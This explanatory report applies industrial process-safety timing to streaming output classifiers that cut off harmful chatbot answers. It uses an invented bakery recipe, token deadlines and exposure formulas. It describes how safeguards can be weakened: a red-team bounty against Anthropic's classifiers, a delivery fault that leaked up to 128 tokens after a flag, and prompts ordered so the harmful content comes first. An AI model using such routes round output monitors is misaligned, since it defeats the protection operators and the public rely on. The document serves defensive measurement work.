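# Streaming output classifiers and process safety time: can a harmful answer be stopped early enough?

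## Streamed answers, output classifiers and the problem of timing

A streaming output classifier is a program that checks a language model's answer as the model writes it and can cut the answer off partway. Companies that offer chatbots use these classifiers to keep harmful material, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, from people who ask for it. Readers usually see the text as the model writes it, so part of a harmful answer may already be on the screen when the classifier reacts. The protection therefore also depends on how early the classifier stops the answer.

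### How an answer reaches the reader

A language model generates an answer one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, and the model works out each new token from the prompt and the tokens it has already produced. Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for customers of its Azure cloud service, likens this to a loop in a computer program, in which n tokens take n rounds. The whole text that a model would produce in answer to one prompt is a completion, and the part generated so far is a prefix. After the fortieth token of a 200-token completion, the prefix is 40 tokens long, and no check can read the other 160 tokens because they do not exist yet.

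According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its interface by default generates the entire output before sending it in a single response. Developers can turn on streaming instead, and the service then sends tokens as the model generates them. In OpenAI's sample stream, a joke arrives in a dozen messages, most of them containing a single word.

Streaming does not make the model any faster. Microsoft gives the total time as a simple sum:

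time to last token = time to first token + (time between tokens × number of tokens)

An answer takes the same total time with or without streaming, but streaming lets the user start reading before it is finished. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists about 3 seconds to the first token of the answer and 49 tokens per second after that, with reasoning time at its lowest setting. At those speeds, an answer of 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words, takes about 15 seconds to complete. With streaming, the user can start reading after about 3 seconds instead of waiting all 15. Anthropic's model of the same month is a little faster, at 55 to 69 tokens per second according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*.

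NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* compares streamed and unstreamed answers with safety checks switched on. Over 20 requests to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the mean wait for the first token was 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. The slowest unstreamed request took 7.4 seconds to show anything. The sample is small, but the formula predicts a gap of this kind.

Developers have good reason to stream. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* calls it "the single most effective approach" to making users wait less. Microsoft adds that many programs time out when a request returns nothing for too long. Streaming matters less when nobody is reading along, as in bulk translation, or when the model reasons for a long time before it answers. At its maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra takes about 200 seconds to reach the first token of the answer, and writing 600 tokens then takes only 13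 more seconds. Holding the answer back until the full text has been checked would therefore add relatively little to the wait. In ordinary chat, the same delay would make the wait several times as long.

### What an output classifier does

An output classifier is a model that reads the text another model has written and estimates whether it is harmful. Some classifiers sort text into grades. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each with four severity levels from safe to high. Others return a score, which might run from 0 for harmless to 1 for certainly harmful. The operator then picks a threshold, such as 0.8, and the system blocks any text that scores at or above it.

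The operator also has to choose which text to score. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, distinguish full detection, in which the classifier judges the complete output, from partial detection, in which it judges the output midway and can end it there. Full detection gives the classifier all the evidence, but it fits badly with streaming. As Li and colleagues point out, the operator must either hold the answer back until it has been judged, which brings back the delay, or send it at once and withdraw it after the user has seen it. The moderation scores that OpenAI offers developers alongside an answer are a form of full detection, since they arrive only after the full output is available, even when the answer streams.

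Partial detection avoids waiting for the full answer, but it is a harder task. OpenAI warns developers that streaming makes moderation more difficult because partial completions may be harder to evaluate. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba and Wataoka, 2026) notes that a classifier checking the user's prompt has the complete text when it begins, whereas one checking a streamed answer has to judge a fragment.

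Large providers already use partial detection. Azure's filter normally withholds all content when it catches a completion that is not streamed, but when it catches a streamed one, the customer keeps every segment sent before the detection. Anthropic's models have worked in a similar way since Claude 4. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers that the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal", and its sample response includes the fragment of text already sent. Anthropic also tells developers to reset the conversation before continuing, which protects the next answer but does not remove text already on the user's screen.

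One compromise is to hold back a stretch of text, check it and then release it. OpenAI suggests this kind of chunking for output that needs moderation. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes it as the default on Amazon's Bedrock service, with some added delay.

### False alarms and misses

A classifier can raise a false alarm, stopping a harmless answer, or miss a harmful answer and let it through. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones. Li and colleagues think the operator should set this balance to suit the use. A filter on content for children should miss very little, even if it interrupts more often, while a customer-service assistant that keeps breaking off for no reason will annoy its users.

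Even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most interruptions are mistakes, because most traffic is harmless. Suppose a service produces 100,000 answers a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier with a miss rate of 5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent stops 95 of the harmful answers. It also interrupts about 400 harmless ones, so about four out of five interruptions are mistakes.

Those invented rates are close to what one developer has reported. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic that checks both prompts and answers for material on chemical weapons. Its output classifier produces a score at every token and stops the stream when the score passes the threshold. The guarded model refused more than 95 percent of a set of test prompts designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 14 percent for the same model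 without classifiers. Its refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher than without the classifiers. Nearly all of those extra refusals were false alarms if the traffic was almost entirely harmless. An earlier prototype, which the team tuned mainly for robustness, refused far more often.

Checking at every token gives a harmless answer more chances to set off a false alarm. A 600-token answer gets 600 scores, and a single score above the threshold ends it. The system cannot then use the next sentence to correct the mistake, because that sentence is never generated.

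Some harmful answers get through because they were never checked. If Azure's filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, and the response includes an error message that the developer has to look for.

### A secret recipe, cut at three points

A harmless case makes the timing problem easier to see. Suppose that a bakery called Marlow's puts a chatbot on its website. The bakery's one secret is the recipe for its ginger biscuits, and an output classifier is there to protect it. A customer talks the chatbot into answering anyway, and the full completion would run to ten sentences:

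1. Marlow's has baked its ginger biscuits in the same shop since 1962.
2. Customers often ask why they taste so different from other ginger biscuits.
3. Like most biscuits, they contain flour, butter, sugar and egg.
4. Unlike most bakers, ours brown the butter in a pan before they mix it in.
5. Besides ginger, the spices are cardamom and a little white pepper.
6. For 500 grams of flour, take 12 grams of ginger, 3 of cardamom and 1 of pepper.
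7. Add 250 grams of butter, 200 of dark sugar, 90 of malt syrup and one egg.
8. Leave the dough in the fridge for two days.
9. Bake the biscuits for eleven minutes at 170 degrees.
10. They keep for three weeks in a tin.

To keep the arithmetic simple, count every sentence as 20 tokens, which makes a completion of 200.

If the classifier cuts the answer off after sentence two, the customer has learned some shop history but no secrets. If the cut comes after sentence five, the customer knows about the browned butter, the cardamom and the pepper. Those are real secrets, but without the quantities a rival would still need weeks of trial batches. After sentence nine, the rival has everything it needs. The cut then withholds only the advice about the tin, so the bakery is no better off than it would be without a classifier.

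In all three cases, the completion gave away the recipe, the classifier's score correctly crossed the threshold, and the answer stopped, so counting misses and false alarms would show three identical successes.

If the bakery lowered the threshold to cut answers off sooner, it would tend to get more false alarms, because the early sentences look much like harmless ones. Sentence three, which mentions flour, butter, sugar and egg, could just as well open a reply to a customer with an egg allergy, and a classifier strict enough to stop there would stop that reply too. Only measurement can show how much earlier a better classifier could make the cut without adding false alarms.

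At 50 tokens per second, the whole recipe takes four seconds to appear. Only 1.6 seconds pass between the start of sentence four, where the secrets begin, and the end of sentence seven, which gives the last quantity. The customer doesn't need to read that fast, because text can stay on the screen or be copied into another document.

Even a prompt verdict is not enough if the system keeps sending text after it. Sharma and colleagues invited outsiders to attack an early version of their system, with rewards of up to $15,000. One report at first seemed to show a universal method of defeating it. The cause turned out to be a fault in the delivery software, which had let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the output as harmful. On the bakery's website, if the classifier flagged an answer at the end of sentence three, before any secret was out, the same fault could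 still let through everything up to the end of sentence nine, making the detection useless.

Engineers who design automatic shutdowns for chemical plants have long worked with this problem. A shutdown must be fast enough as well as reliable, because a valve that always closes, but only after the tank has overflowed, does not prevent the spill. Engineers therefore compare its response time with the process safety time, which is the interval between a failure and the accident that follows if nothing intervenes.

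## Process safety time and response time in industrial plants

Suppose a vessel in a chemical plant takes in gas through a pipe, and a control valve on the pipe normally holds the pressure at 80 bar. The control valve sticks open, and the pressure starts to climb by 1 bar every second. The vessel will burst at 110 bar. To prevent this, a second valve on the same pipe shuts automatically when the pressure reaches 100 bar.

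Engineers call an automatic protection of this kind a safety instrumented function (SIF). The main rules for it are in IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for chemical plants, refineries and similar industries, and in IEC 61508, the more general standard it is based on. *IS/IEC 61511-1* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2009), which is identical to the international text of 2003, divides the equipment into three parts. A sensor measures the condition of the process, here the pressure. A logic solver, usually an industrial computer, compares the measurement with the trip point, the value at which the function has to act. A final element then takes the physical action that brings the process to a safe state. Here that element is the second valve, which makes the vessel safe by stopping more gas from entering.

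The accompanying guidelines, Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008), give the example of a SIF that closes a certain valve within 5 seconds when the pressure in a certain vessel reaches 100 bar. The function's description includes the time limit and what counts as success. An instruction to shut off the steam to a heater doesn't specify how completely or how fast. For some heaters, cutting the flow below 10 percent within a minute may be enough, while other processes need a tight seal within a few seconds.

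The trip point must be above the normal operating range and below the dangerous value, with an allowance for measurement error and for the time the equipment needs to respond. The vessel's trip point of 100 bar is 20 bar above its normal pressure and 10 bar below its bursting pressure.

### Where the clock starts

IEC 61511 defines process safety time (PST) as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event. The 2003 guidelines already contained this definition. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) explains that the 2016 edition made PST one of the standard's formal terms and added a note that it is a property of the process only. A faster valve therefore does not change it. For the vessel, the PST is 30 seconds, the time the pressure takes to rise from 80 to 110 bar.

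IEC 61508 defines the end of the interval slightly differently. The interval there runs from the failure to "the time by which action has to be completed" to prevent the hazardous event, as quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*. The two definitions give different end times when the process keeps changing after the action is complete. If the pipe beyond the second valve held enough gas to raise the pressure by another 2 bar, the valve would have to be shut by 28 seconds, even though an unprotected vessel would burst at 30. The note in IEC 61511 covers such lags by requiring the SIF to finish early enough to allow for them.

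The starting point is a bigger problem because the SIF's sensor measures pressure and cannot detect that the control valve has stuck. The SIF does nothing until the pressure reaches the trip point after 20 seconds, so it has only the last 10 of the 30 seconds to respond.

An engineer who overlooks this can approve a design that acts too late. Suppose the second valve takes 12 seconds to shut, and the sensor and logic solver take one second each. The total response time of 14 seconds is less than half the PST of 30 seconds, but the response begins at 20 seconds and ends at 34, four seconds after the vessel has burst.

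In *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast*, Ed Marszal, a member of the IEC 61511 committee, describes the same mistake with a chemical reactor whose cooling pump fails. Coolant keeps flowing for a while and the reactor then warms slowly, so minutes may pass before the temperature reaches the trip point. Marszal wants engineers not to count that time. In January 2025 he said that the next edition would base the requirement on a new term, "maximum equipment response time", which counts only the time left once the SIF can detect that it has to act. Process safety time will stay in the standard because so many people use it. More than a year later, the set of standards that IEC (2026) put on sale in February still contained the 2016 text. IEC 61508 is also under revision. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on a third edition, and The 61508 Association's *Standards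 Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

Other engineers have found their own ways around the problem. An article on a refinery project by the engineering company Fluor, in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), splits the interval in two:

process safety time = time to trip + available SIF response time

The vessel's 30 seconds consist of 20 before the trip point and 10 after it. In *Specifying SIF Response Time* (2022), the engineer Harvey Dearden keeps the old term, "process safety time", but measures it from the trip point, because the moment of the original failure may be impossible to determine. The vessel's process safety time is therefore 30 seconds under IEC 61511 and 10 seconds under Dearden's definition. Either definition works as long as engineers compare the SIF's response time with the 10 seconds after the trip point.

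Engineers have to work out the length of the interval from knowledge of the process. According to PTQ, many modern projects calculate it with a computer simulation of the plant. Sometimes a cautious assumption is enough. Analog Devices gives the example of an uncaged robot that has to stop before an approaching person can reach it. Machine safety standards generally assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so a scanner that detects the person 3.2 metres away leaves about two seconds. The time is shorter if the robot is moving towards the person or the person reaches out.

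### Adding up the response

Dearden writes the requirement as a sum, with PST counted from the trip point:

sensor time + logic time + final-element time < PST − potential trip delay

The potential trip delay is the time lost if the SIF trips late because its setting is slightly off. If the vessel's sensor reads 1 bar too low, the SIF trips at a true pressure of 101 bar, one second late. That leaves nine seconds, which is not enough for the 14-second design.

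The valve accounts for most of those 14 seconds. Marszal's rule of thumb is that a valve moves about an inch per second, so a twelve-inch valve needs about 12 seconds. A modern sensor or logic solver typically takes 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. The typical figures in PTQ range from half a second to two seconds per inch, depending on how the valve is driven. At half a second per inch, the same valve would shut in 6 seconds, and the total would be 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 seconds, just within the nine-second limit.

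The engineer could also keep the slow valve and lower the trip point to 94 bar. That would leave 16 seconds before the burst, or 15 after subtracting the potential trip delay, which is enough for a 14-second response. But the trip point would be closer to normal pressure, so harmless swings would shut the plant down more often. The bakery with the ginger biscuits faced the same trade-off when it considered a lower threshold for its classifier.

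Marszal's company normally starts from a total response time of 10 seconds, with one for the sensor, one for the logic solver and eight for the final element. Its engineers then check each SIF for exceptions. A 30-inch valve may need 30 seconds, which is acceptable only if the process allows it. A compressor spinning too fast may have to stop within a second or two. Marszal insists on a separate limit for each component because a valve supplier cannot use a limit for the whole function.

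A temperature sensor can be the slow part of the response. A thermometer in a pipe usually sits in a thermowell, a protective metal sleeve that has to heat up before the thermometer can register the change. PTQ gives 5 to 40 seconds as typical for a thermowell. In the Fluor project, at a British refinery, sprays of water cooled the steam flowing to older pipework. The old pipes had a design temperature of 280 degrees Celsius, compared with 480 for the new ones upstream. If the sprays failed, a temperature sensor had to detect the hot steam and a valve had to cut it off before the old pipes overheated.

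In PTQ's method, the available time starts when the steam reaches the trip temperature, so the thermowell delay counts as part of the SIF's response. In Marszal's, it starts when the inside of the thermowell reaches that temperature, so the delay isn't counted. Suppose the pipe overheats 25 seconds after the steam reaches the trip temperature, and the thermowell delay accounts for 15 of those seconds. An engineer who uses PTQ's 25 seconds but leaves out the thermowell delay, as Marszal's method allows, will choose a valve that can finish up to 15 seconds too late.

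The times in the sum should be worst cases. A response that averages 8 seconds but sometimes takes 11 will sometimes be too late for the vessel. Analog Devices cites a standard for industrial networks that allows measurements only as a plausibility check on a worst-case calculation, because a test may miss the slowest response. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, adds to its definition of PST that the system should respond quickly enough under worst-case conditions.

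Checking for problems only at intervals adds to the delay. The 2003 guidelines apply this to a continuously operating SIF that is the only protection against an accident. The SIF tests itself for faults, and a fault that appears just after one test stays hidden until the next. The time between tests plus the time to reach a safe state should therefore be less than the PST.

### How much margin to leave

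A common rule of thumb is that the response time should be less than half the PST, but this factor of two doesn't protect against measuring the PST from the wrong starting point. If the vessel's PST is measured from the original failure, half of it is 15 seconds, and the 14-second design passes even though the vessel would burst before the valve closed. Half the PST is only 5 seconds when measured from the trip point, so the 8-second design fails the rule even though it would close the valve in time.

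Marszal does not think a SIF has to respond within half the process safety time. He says some engineers borrow the figure from the Nyquist theorem, which is about how often to sample a signal. Dearden takes the rule more seriously and says the spare half allows for ageing. Deposits make valves stick, seals wear, and sensors become slower, so a SIF that is fast enough when new may be too slow after some years of service. The margin has to cover this increase in response time over what Dearden calls the mission time, the period until maintenance returns the equipment to its original condition.

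If a SIF uses exactly half the PST when new, its response time can double before it is late. Over a mission time of ten years, a steady increase of 10 percent of the original value each year produces a doubling. If the growth compounds, the annual rate g has to satisfy e^(10g) = 2, which gives g = ln 2 / 10, or about 7 percent. An engineer who applies the 50 percent rule to a ten-year mission is therefore allowing for growth at one of these rates, usually without knowing it. Dearden's figures for steady growth show how much the answer depends on the margin and the mission time:

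| Response time when new, as a share of PST | Growth per year that uses up the margin in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 75% | 6.6% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Dearden finds the 7 and 10 percent rates "disconcertingly high" and would question the design of a SIF that slowed down that quickly. He suggests starting with these rates only where deposits, corrosion or swelling seals are likely and nobody has better data. He suggests 2 percent a year for valves and sensors in clean service, and 0.5 percent for logic solvers and electrical switches. At 0.5 percent, a SIF could take about 95 percent of the PST to respond when new and still respond in time ten years later.

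If the gas is clean and the response time grows steadily, these rates lengthen the vessel's 8-second response to about 8.7 seconds after five years and about 9.5 seconds after ten, which is over the nine-second limit. The fast valve is therefore acceptable if the plant overhauls the equipment every five years. The 50 percent rule would have excluded this solution. If the gas left deposits and the valve slowed by 10 percent a year, the response would pass nine seconds in less than two years.

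The method's accuracy depends on the growth rates. Dearden offers his rates "for want of anything better" and recommends measuring the response again after perhaps three, six and twelve months, then correcting the estimate. Only the reasoning carries over to other fields. A streaming classifier has no seals that swell, so its margin would need another basis, such as slower responses when the servers are busy.

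### What a late function is worth

Engineers measure the reliability of a safety instrumented function (SIF) by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. IEC 61511 sorts SIFs into four safety integrity levels on this basis. At level 1, the PFD is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, up to level 4, where the PFD is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

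These figures go into a layer of protection analysis, a simple estimate of how often an accident will happen. The analyst takes the frequency of the initial failure and multiplies it by the PFD of each safeguard. Suppose that the vessel's control valve sticks open once in ten years. The SIF has a PFD of 0.01, and there is also a relief valve, which opens by itself at high pressure and lets gas escape, with a PFD of 0.1. The estimate is

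0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per year,

or one burst in 10,000 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of each other and of the initial failure. A safeguard that qualifies for such credit is called an independent protection layer (IPL). The 2003 guidelines give the example of a tank whose control system and SIF share one level sensor. If the sensor gets stuck at a low reading, the control system keeps filling the tank, and the SIF does not stop it because it receives the same reading. Primatech mentions other criteria a company may apply, such as whether the safeguard was designed for that purpose.

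An IPL must also respond quickly enough to stop the accident it is there to prevent, which Barnard and Creel (2015) call a key condition in *Impacts of Process Safety Time on Layer of Protection Analysis*. They add that estimating the PST and specifying the response times is more complex than it looks, and that engineers often defer it.

The 14-second design shows what can go wrong. If its parts are reliable, a calculation from their failure rates will still give a PFD of 0.01, since the valve shuts 99 times out of 100. But it shuts after the burst every time. For preventing the burst, the correct factor is 1, and the estimate becomes

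0.1 per year × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01 per year,

or one burst in 100 years. The analyst who gave the SIF full credit was wrong by a factor of 100. More reliable parts would not help, because the design is too slow even when everything works. Dearden separates the two problems in the same way: the PFD covers random faults that make a response late, whereas systematic slowness needs a remedy in the design.

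A function can also be fast enough for some failures and too slow for others. Suppose that in one case out of five, the pressure in the vessel rises by 2 bar per second instead of 1. The vessel then bursts 5 seconds after the trip point, so the 8-second design acts too late. Out of 100 demands, it would fail to prevent 20 fast bursts and about one slow one. Its effective PFD would be about 0.21, although the valve fails to shut on only 1 demand in 100.

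### Prevention and mitigation

A valve that shuts four seconds after the burst still stops more gas from flowing into the leak, which may keep a fire smaller. Under IEC 61511, an action counts as mitigation if it reduces the consequences of a hazardous event, and as prevention if it reduces how often the event occurs. The standard's example of mitigation is releasing the pressure from equipment in an emergency, after detectors confirm a fire or a gas leak.

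If a valve closes too late to prevent the burst, an analyst can therefore still give it credit for limiting the damage. That requires separate evidence that the valve limits the damage, and the valve has a separate deadline for doing so. If the escaping gas takes a minute to reach a furnace, a valve that shuts in 14 seconds may well make a difference, while one that takes two minutes may not.

The 2003 edition of the standard had a figure that divided safety instrumented functions (SIFs) into preventive and mitigating types. Primatech notes that the 2016 edition dropped the division. One valve can belong to both types, since it may prevent a burst when the pressure rises slowly but only limit the damage when the pressure rises fast.

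The label also depends on which event the analyst wants to prevent. The late valve does not prevent the burst, but it might prevent an explosion at the furnace. Primatech points out that there is no unique way to define hazardous events, which makes their risks harder to assess. The analyst has to choose the event before calculating a PST, just as a chatbot operator has to decide how much of an answer amounts to the harm.

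## When a partial answer is already harmful

Most of the 200 tokens in the bakery's recipe answer contain nothing secret. The harm onset, which is the first token that carries harmful content, comes in sentence four, where the answer mentions the browned butter. Critical disclosure comes later, when the reader has received enough harmful content to count as the harm the operator wants to prevent. If the bakery decides that a rival needs all the quantities, critical disclosure comes at the end of sentence seven.

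Here, the token deadline means the number of tokens from harm onset to critical disclosure. It corresponds to process safety time. The recipe's token deadline is 80, counted from the start of sentence four (token 61) through the end of sentence seven (token 140). A stop prevents the harm if it takes effect before the last of those 80 tokens reaches the customer. If the bakery considers revealing even one secret unacceptable, critical disclosure coincides with harm onset and the deadline is one token.

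Unlike the vessel's pressure sensor, which had nothing to react to until the pressure reached 100 bar, a classifier can read the 60 harmless tokens before the harmful text begins and, in some systems, the customer's request. It may therefore stop the answer before any secret appears. The token deadline applies only after the harmful text has begun.

### Why tokens are a better clock than seconds

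Engineers measure process safety time in seconds because the physical process determines how quickly a failure becomes dangerous. The speed of text output depends on the provider's hardware and software, and it changes often. The recipe's 80 critical tokens take 1.6 seconds at GPT-6 Astra's speed but 1.2 seconds at the upper speed figure for Claude Fable 5.1. A deadline in seconds would need revising with every faster model, even though the customer receives the same secrets.

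The customer's reading speed does not extend the deadline, because a program can record each word as it arrives for the customer to read later.

The operator cannot take the words back either. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with video that a model releases in short chunks. A moderator can still block an ordinary image after the model has drawn it, but viewers have already seen a streamed chunk. Cao and colleagues therefore judge a safeguard by how many harmful frames it lets through before it acts.

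Seconds still matter when the deadline is measured in tokens, because a classifier needs time to compute its score. If the system keeps sending text to the reader at 50 tokens per second while the classifier runs, a 0.2-second delay uses up 10 tokens of the deadline.

Token counts also have a weakness, because different models split the same text differently. To compare classifiers built on several model families, Kavumba and Wataoka turned the tokens back into text and measured every classifier against the token positions of one family, Qwen. A deadline of 80 tokens likewise means little unless the operator records which model's tokens it counts.

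### Finding the first harmful token

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADTGuard* that most public safety datasets label a whole answer as harmful or harmless without marking where the harm begins. Labeling each token by hand takes a lot of work. An easier method is to copy the answer's label onto every token, but that would label the bakery's opening remark about 1962 as harmful, along with the list of quantities.

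Kavumba and Wataoka tested timing on 813 harmful answers from a benchmark that marks only the sentence in which the harm begins. That sentence usually opens with neutral words, so they counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the sentence. Under that rule, a stop at the end of the recipe's fourth sentence is on time, and it leaves most of the 80 tokens unused. But if the marked sentence contained a password, a stop at its end would also count as on time, even though the password would already have been shown. The marked sentence is the first one in 91 percent of the examples, so the benchmark contains few answers that turn harmful late.

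Developers can also train a classifier by assuming where the harm begins. *Kelp* (2025) describes a classifier that reads the language model's internal activations and is trained on the assumption that a harmful answer starts out harmless and turns harmful later. Wei and colleagues object that this kind of rule imposes the same pattern on every harmful answer, even though the harm begins at different points in different answers.

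Human annotators for *NExT-Guard* (2026) marked the onset of harm, defined as the first token with explicit harmful content, in 300 answers whose harmful passages were easy to locate. Two existing classifiers, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream and the monitor that Li and colleagues built, tended to stop the answers before that token. *NExT-Guard* treats these stops as premature and attributes them to an overreaction to keywords. But an early stop helps meet a deadline, and all of these answers later became harmful. Only a test on harmless answers that begin in the same way would show whether the two classifiers predicted the harm well or simply stop too many answers.

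Some answers have no clear first token to mark as harmful. Cao and colleagues give the example of a video in which a figure steps over a railing. Each frame looks unremarkable by itself, but the order of the frames makes the sequence unsafe. Text can work the same way. The flour, butter, sugar and egg in sentence three of the recipe are no secret, but the customer needs them to make sense of the quantities in sentences six and seven. Annotators who choose passages that are easy to locate leave such cases out.

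### How quickly the harm builds up

The deadline for stopping an answer depends mostly on how the harmful content is spread through it. The invented figures below compare three answers, with tokens counted from harm onset and critical disclosure set at the point where half of the harmful content has appeared.

| Answer | Harmful content out after 5 tokens | After 50 | After 100 | After 200 | Token deadline |
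|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A door code or a slur | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5 or fewer |
| Instructions in equal steps | 2.5% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100 |
| Clues to a hiding place, named in the last words | 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 100% | almost 200 |

A classifier that reacts only after the onset is very unlikely to stop the door code in time, because at 50 tokens per second the code's five tokens take a tenth of a second. The operator would have to predict the code before it appears or hold back the latest tokens until the classifier has checked them. For the instructions, the operator has two seconds, and stopping the output halfway through that time still leaves the reader with a quarter of the content. For the hiding place, the operator could stop the output 150 tokens after the onset and still protect the secret.

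Placing the deadline at half of the content also assumes that the steps do harm only in combination. Suppose a classifier cuts off a list of harmful suggestions after the first four. The stop may have come in time if the suggestions work only together, but if each one does harm by itself, the deadline passed with the first.

The person asking can shorten the token deadline, and a faster classifier does not lengthen it, just as a faster valve does not lengthen process safety time. Suppose the customer tells the bakery's chatbot to skip the introduction and begin with the quantities. Sentences six and seven then come first, the deadline falls from 80 tokens to 40, and the classifier loses the 60 harmless tokens of warning. An engineer sizes a valve for one vessel whose behaviour is known, but a chatbot's operator has to expect answers structured in any way, including some that an attacker has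 arranged to become harmful as quickly as possible. An average deadline would therefore be a poor basis for the design.

### Measuring how much got out

A deadline divides stops into those in time and those too late. Exposure is the amount of harmful content released before the stop. Cao and colleagues define it for a video of N chunks as

E = h_ν + h_(ν+1) + … + h_m, where m = min(τ − 1, N)

Here h_t is the number of harmful frames in chunk t, and ν (nu) is the index of the first harmful chunk, the onset. The stopping time τ (tau) is the index of the chunk at which the safeguard acts. That chunk never reaches the viewer, so the sum ends one chunk earlier. If the safeguard acts at or before the onset, the exposure is zero. If it never acts, τ is N + 1 and the sum runs to the end of the video. In the paper's main test, 81-frame videos made from unsafe prompts contained an average of 46.25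 harmful frames when nothing stopped them.

For text, t can number the tokens instead, with h_t as the harmful content that token t adds. Choosing a unit of harm is difficult because tokens have no natural equivalent of a harmful frame. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced a similar choice in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, which measures how AI agents leak private data. They count whole items, such as stored records, document snippets or form fields, and separate those an agent used internally from those an outsider could recover from what it showed.

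In the recipe, the natural item to count is a secret fact. Sentence four contains one, the browned butter, and sentence five contains two, the cardamom and the pepper. Sentences six and seven give four quantities each, sentence eight adds the two days in the fridge, and sentence nine adds the baking time and temperature, for a total of 14 facts. A cut after sentence two gives an exposure of 0, a cut after sentence five gives 3, and a cut after sentence nine gives all 14. A count of hits and misses showed no difference between those three cuts.

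The same numbers give an exact definition of the deadline. If H is the amount of harmful content that the operator regards as the harm itself, critical disclosure is the first token c at which the running total h_ν + … + h_c reaches H. Then

token deadline = c − ν + 1

and a stop is in time if τ is no greater than c. The bakery's insistence on all the quantities means that H = 11 facts, which puts c at token 140 and gives the deadline of 80.

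In this formula, τ has to be the first token the reader does not receive, which may come well after the classifier flags the answer. Sharma and colleagues found a delivery fault that let through up to 128 tokens after a flag. If the classifier flags the recipe at token 60 and delivery stops at once, τ is 61 and the exposure is 0. If 128 more tokens get through, τ is 189 and the exposure is 14.

A simpler measure counts everything released after the onset, harmful or not. Cao and colleagues also calculated this and got 53.53 frames instead of 46.25, or 15.7 percent more. The difference is small because harmful video tends to stay harmful, and 91.6 percent of the chunks after an onset were also harmful. The simple count is less informative for text. The recipe releases 140 tokens after its onset, but most of them are ordinary words that reveal nothing harmful. The count is still useful as an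 upper limit on the harmful content released, because it only requires judging where the onset is.

Counting leaked facts takes more judgment, because a model can reveal a fact in different words. Huang and colleagues found that searching for exact matches missed leaks that an attacker could use. For example, a chatbot that writes "a dozen grams of ginger" reveals the quantity, but a search for "12 grams" would miss it.

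Whether exposure or the deadline is the better measure depends on the harm. In a public chat, each further insult hurts someone, so a late stop is still useful and deserves credit as mitigation in the terms of IEC 61511. For the bakery, stopping after sentence eight instead of sentence ten lowers the exposure from 14 facts to 12, but the rival already has every quantity, so the earlier stop does nothing about the event the bakery wanted to prevent.

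### Half the detail of an unguarded answer

The bakery's owner can choose H by asking what a rival would need from the recipe. For forbidden questions in science, Sharma and colleagues used a rubric, a checklist of what a full answer contains. To build it, they collected five answers to each question from a version of their model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. A language model listed the key phrases in each answer and grouped them by topic, and the team merged the five lists into one rubric. A typical answer contained between 8 and 18 topics. Another language model then counted how many of the rubric's topics a suspect answer covered.

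The outsiders paid to attack the system earned credit for a question if their answer scored at least half the average for unguarded answers. That threshold is less than half of the rubric. The rubric merged five unguarded answers that had each left something out, so most unguarded answers covered only about two-thirds of it. With a rubric of 12 topics, the average unguarded score would be about 8, and an answer could pass as having "half the detail" with only 4 topics, a third of the rubric.

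The team's later automated tests used a stricter standard for safety. A text counted as unsafe if it reached a quarter of the unguarded score, with a minimum of two topics, and a language model confirmed that it answered the question. In the example, a text covering 2 of the 12 topics could count as unsafe.

In the attack programme, the estimate of how much leaked depended heavily on how much detail an answer needed to count as a success. When half the detail of an unguarded answer was enough, nine reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions. When the team required a level of detail similar to an unguarded answer, no report succeeded on more than five. No report answered all ten under either threshold, so the main finding was the same.

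In the recipe example, using a partial score as the threshold shortens the deadline. An unguarded answer contains 14 facts, so half the score is seven, and the seventh fact comes at the end of sentence six. This moves critical disclosure from token 140 to token 120 and cuts the deadline from 80 tokens to 60. A quarter of the score requires only four facts. The fourth, the amount of flour, comes a few words into sentence six, which leaves a deadline of about 45 tokens. A stop at token 130 would be too late under the half-score rule but in time under the bakery's own rule. However, a customer with seven facts still does not know how much butter, sugar or syrup to use.

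Half is a reasonable threshold for paying rewards, but an answer doesn't suddenly become useful to a reader at that point. A rubric gives every topic the same weight, while a rival who has already guessed the spices may need only the amount of malt syrup. In a simplified model of the effect on a novice, Sharma and colleagues assume a 95 percent chance of completing a step with full detail, 50 percent with half the detail and 5 percent with less. These figures are assumptions too, but they describe partial information more plausibly than a single cut-off does.

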